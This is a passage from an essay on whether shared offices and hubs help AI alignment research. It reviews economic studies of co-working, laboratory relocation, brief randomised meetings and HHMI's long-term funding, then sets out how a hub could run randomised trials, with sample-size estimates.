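These two impressions are consistent if the office mostly helped people with work they were already doing. Miller's conversation with Conmy would not have counted as a new project, and the person running the building would probably never have heard about it. A host who judges a hub by its new collaborations will therefore miss some of its value. Users' accounts, though, will not reveal harms such as time lost to chat or pressure to conform.

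### Start-ups that did not choose their neighbours

People who sit together usually have a reason to, so it is hard to tell whether sitting together changed their work. Economists have looked for cases where seating depended on something else.

In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 start-ups in one of the largest shared technology offices in the United States, using data from 30 months starting in August 2014. The building had five floors and about 200 rooms. When a room became free, the managers gave it to a start-up from a waiting list, with priority for local and technology companies. The placement wasn't a lottery, although NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment* describes it as random. But start-ups in neighbouring rooms were no more alike than other pairs in the characteristics the researchers checked, such as industry and the share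 of women on the team.

The researchers then checked, for 10,840 pairs of start-ups on the same floor, whether one began using a web tool that the other already used, such as website error-tracking software. Start-ups within 20 metres of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to do this, with an uncertainty range of about 0.3 to 4.7 points. Beyond 20 metres, companies on the same floor had no more influence on each other than companies on different floors.

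Kitchens and other common areas extended that range. Among start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart, only those whose shortest route to each other crossed a common area benefited, by over 4 points according to NBER. The building also held a Friday lunch that drew about 250 people, and Roche and colleagues had records of who came and in what order. Near neighbours were the most likely to attend the same lunches. Pairs that socialised but were otherwise dissimilar learned the most from each other.

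For a host, these findings suggest putting unlike teams close together, placing the kitchen between groups that ought to meet, and not expecting much contact between floors, which matters for Constellation because it has seven. The study compared near neighbours with distant ones, but every start-up had a room in the building, so a funder can't use the results to judge how the start-ups would have done without it.

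### Laboratories moved by asbestos

Catalini, one of the three researchers, had earlier found a more dramatic case at the Jussieu campus in Paris. After France banned asbestos in public buildings, a separate public body began removing it from the campus in 1997 and moved the laboratories in five waves over 17 years. Many laboratories had to move at short notice and had little say over where they went.

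Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, matched the laboratories' locations to 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as those in different buildings. During the moves, when the asbestos work largely determined where laboratories went, that advantage shrank to 14 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original gap must have come from laboratories choosing to be near their partners, so an evaluator who compared neighbours with non-neighbours before 1997 would have overestimated the effect of sharing a building.

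Catalini estimated the effect of proximity itself by comparing each pair of laboratories with the same pair at other times, using pairs that hadn't moved together to account for general trends. The clearance put 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248. Moving into the same building made a pair about 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. The effect was largest for laboratories in distant subjects, which would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Separation had no significant effect on whether a pair collaborated.

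That last result is good news for hubs with short placements. If people need proximity mainly to find each other, a fellow who spends three months in Berkeley may keep the benefit after going home. But separated pairs produced fewer highly cited papers together, so distance still made the work harder.

Two other results are less encouraging. Laboratories in the same building grew more alike in their topics and in the papers they cited, even outside their joint work. A shared office may therefore slowly narrow the range of approaches, which LISA's founders want to keep wide. New partnerships also partly replaced old ones. During the moves, the share of a laboratory's work done with others in its building rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the share done with laboratories elsewhere on the campus fell by 3.7 points. A hub that counts every collaboration between residents as a gain therefore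 leaves out the collaborations those residents gave up.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

The best-controlled study tested brief meetings rather than a shared office. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with Harvard Medical School on a competition for $50,000 grants in medical imaging. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing posters of each other's ideas. Applications were due about five weeks later.

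Boudreau and colleagues studied roughly 26,600 pairs who attended on the same night. Of the pairs in the same room, 0.28 per cent applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 per cent of those in different rooms. That is a 75 per cent increase from an hour and a half of conversation, but it rests on only 19 pairs from the same room and 33 from different rooms. If sharing a room had no effect, about 11 same-room pairs would have applied together, so the finding amounts to around eight extra pairs. The margin of error is wide, and the result is significant at the 5 or 10 per cent level depending on the statistical model.

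The effect was strongest for researchers in the same clinical area. This seems to conflict with the other two studies, in which people in different fields gained more. Perhaps two specialists in the same area can see within minutes that they should work together, while people from different fields need months of regular conversation to understand each other well enough. If so, a workshop is a cheap way to introduce researchers in the same field, and an office is more useful for those in different fields.

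An office with 100 regular users contains 4,950 possible pairs. At the Harvard rates, about eight of those pairs would apply for a grant together if none had met in a room like the Harvard one, and about 14 if all had. An observer like Pace could easily describe six extra collaborations among 100 people as few, even though they would be an increase of about 75%.

### How far this applies to alignment research

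Like the people in these studies, alignment researchers work in small groups, choose their own partners and depend on know-how that papers often leave out, such as which training methods weren't worth the effort. They probably gain at least something from sitting near each other.

The gain may be smaller, though, because many of them already read the same online forums and went through the same few training programmes. In Paris, proximity helped least when laboratories already worked on similar subjects. Two interpretability researchers who follow each other's posts already know of each other, but an interpretability researcher and a lawyer who writes AI policy might need a shared space to meet.

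The data are also old. The newest are from January 2017, before most researchers regularly spent much of their week on video calls. Remote work could have made offices less necessary or made the remaining time together more valuable, and we can't tell which from these studies.

The economists' measures are even further from what a funder of alignment research wants. A new web tool, a joint paper and a grant application are all signs that people talked. But two alignment researchers could meet at lunch and write a well-cited paper together without affecting whether anyone can control an advanced AI system, and they might even have dropped a better idea to write it.

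### Long-term funding at HHMI

The case for a campus depends more on the freedom a patient employer can give than on neighbours. The best-known evidence comes from HHMI's older programme, which employs scientists who stay in their university laboratories. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared them with similar scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction. NIH grants at the time had shorter review cycles and more closely defined goals, and a failed project made renewal unlikely.

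The comparison group was scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The researchers gave more weight to those whose records looked most like an HHMI investigator's before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed afterwards. They estimated that HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also moved into newer subjects. They published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks.

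Weighting can only adjust for things that appear in the records. HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that an early prize and a publication list don't capture. If so, Azoulay and colleagues credited the funding with some success that was due to that promise. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets and a famous name to attract students, so the length of the funding can't explain all of their success.

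More importantly for a founder, both groups worked at universities, so the study tests a package of long-term money and freedom, not the effect of putting scientists on a campus. A funder could give the same package to a resident organisation at a hub by replacing a one-year grant with a five-year one and accepting in advance that the first idea might fail. Not every campus provides the package either. At Janelia, HHMI cut the rodent researchers' programmes short.

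HHMI could learn more by comparing Janelia's group leaders with the investigators it funds at universities. Both have long-term support from HHMI, so more of any difference between them would be due to the campus. But the groups differ in age, subject and number of staff, and Janelia has so few group leaders that two or three brilliant ones could decide the result. HHMI could also track the finalists it narrowly rejected for Janelia, which would cost little and show how well their careers went elsewhere.

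### A test that a hub could run

A hub admits far more people than a campus, so it could run a proper experiment, most simply by assigning desks at random. A host with an intake of 40 fellows could draw lots to put them in four rooms of ten, then ask a year later who had worked with whom. It could then compare the 180 pairs who shared a room with the 600 who didn't. Training programmes such as those LISA houses could do this with each new cohort at almost no cost. Fellows who need quiet, or who have access to a company's secrets, could sit elsewhere and be excluded from the draw.

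The number of intakes needed depends on how common the outcome is. If 2% of pairs in different rooms work together and sharing a room multiplies that by 3.5, as in Paris, two intakes would probably be enough to detect the effect. An increase of 75%, as at Harvard, would take about eight. But if only 0.16% of pairs in different rooms work together, the host would need roughly 100 intakes. The main outcome should therefore be fairly common, such as commenting on a draft or reusing someone's code. These estimates treat the pairs as independent, which they aren't, because each fellow belongs to 39 pairs and a sociable one can affect the outcome in all of them. The host should therefore allow for more intakes, and check the result by randomly reshuffling the seating plan on a computer a thousand times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

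Assigning desks at random would show the host how to arrange the building, but testing whether the building helps at all requires some people to work elsewhere. Anthropic's fellowship would suit this test because it already accepts people who work remotely. Anthropic and Constellation could ask incoming fellows whether they would be happy to work either at home or in Berkeley, then randomly assign those who said yes to one or the other. Both groups would have the same pay, computing budget and kind of mentoring, so any difference between them beyond chance would come from the office and from living near it.

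Constellation could run a similar lottery for its Visiting Fellowship. It would admit the outstanding applicants, reject the unsuitable ones and draw lots among those its staff couldn't choose between. This would test the effect of the whole fellowship, including free housing and meals. Applicants may also find it fairer to lose a draw than to be rejected on a vague judgement about fit.

Success needs a definition before the draw. One option is for two outside reviewers, who don't know where each person worked, to read that person's best piece of research after 18 months and decide whether it would change what they or their colleagues do. The evaluator should also record who is still working on AI safety, who has moved to an AI company and how similar people's topics have become. If a share *p* of people succeed at home and a share *q* succeed at the hub, the number needed in each group is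 about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

This gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table assumes that half would succeed at home.

| Success at home | Success at the hub | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | About 180 |
| 50% | 60% | About 770 |
| 50% | 55% | About 3,120 |

Anthropic has had just over 200 fellows in less than two years. If a programme of similar size ran the trial and half its fellows agreed to the draw, a trial of 180 people would take three or four years. It could detect only a very large benefit, but words like "crucial" imply a benefit that large. To detect a ten-point improvement, several hubs would probably have to pool their results for years.

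A centre can be worth its cost even if its effect on research is too small for any trial to detect. By the earlier estimate, the Lightcone Offices' meals, events and company were worth paying for if they made a researcher a little over 3 per cent more productive. Research output varies enormously between people, and if its standard deviation is as large as its average, detecting a 3 per cent gain would take about 35,000 researchers, far more than the number who work on alignment. A trial of 180 people that found no clear difference would therefore not be enough reason for a funder to close a hub.

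A trial could also miss benefits because some applicants who lose the draw would work at another hub. If a third of them found desks at an equally good one, a true difference of 20 points would look like 13, and the trial would need about 400 people instead of 180. The trial would also miss how fellows help the residents already in the building. The result wouldn't apply to the strongest applicants to the Visiting Fellowship, because they would skip the draw, though they may need the hub least.

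An outside evaluator should judge the results, since the host's next grant may depend on them. The evaluator should publish the plan before the first draw and follow the people who lose as carefully as those who win, perhaps paying them to answer a yearly survey. If two reviewers each spent a quarter of a day on each person's best work, reviewing 180 people would cost $90,000 at $1,000 a day.
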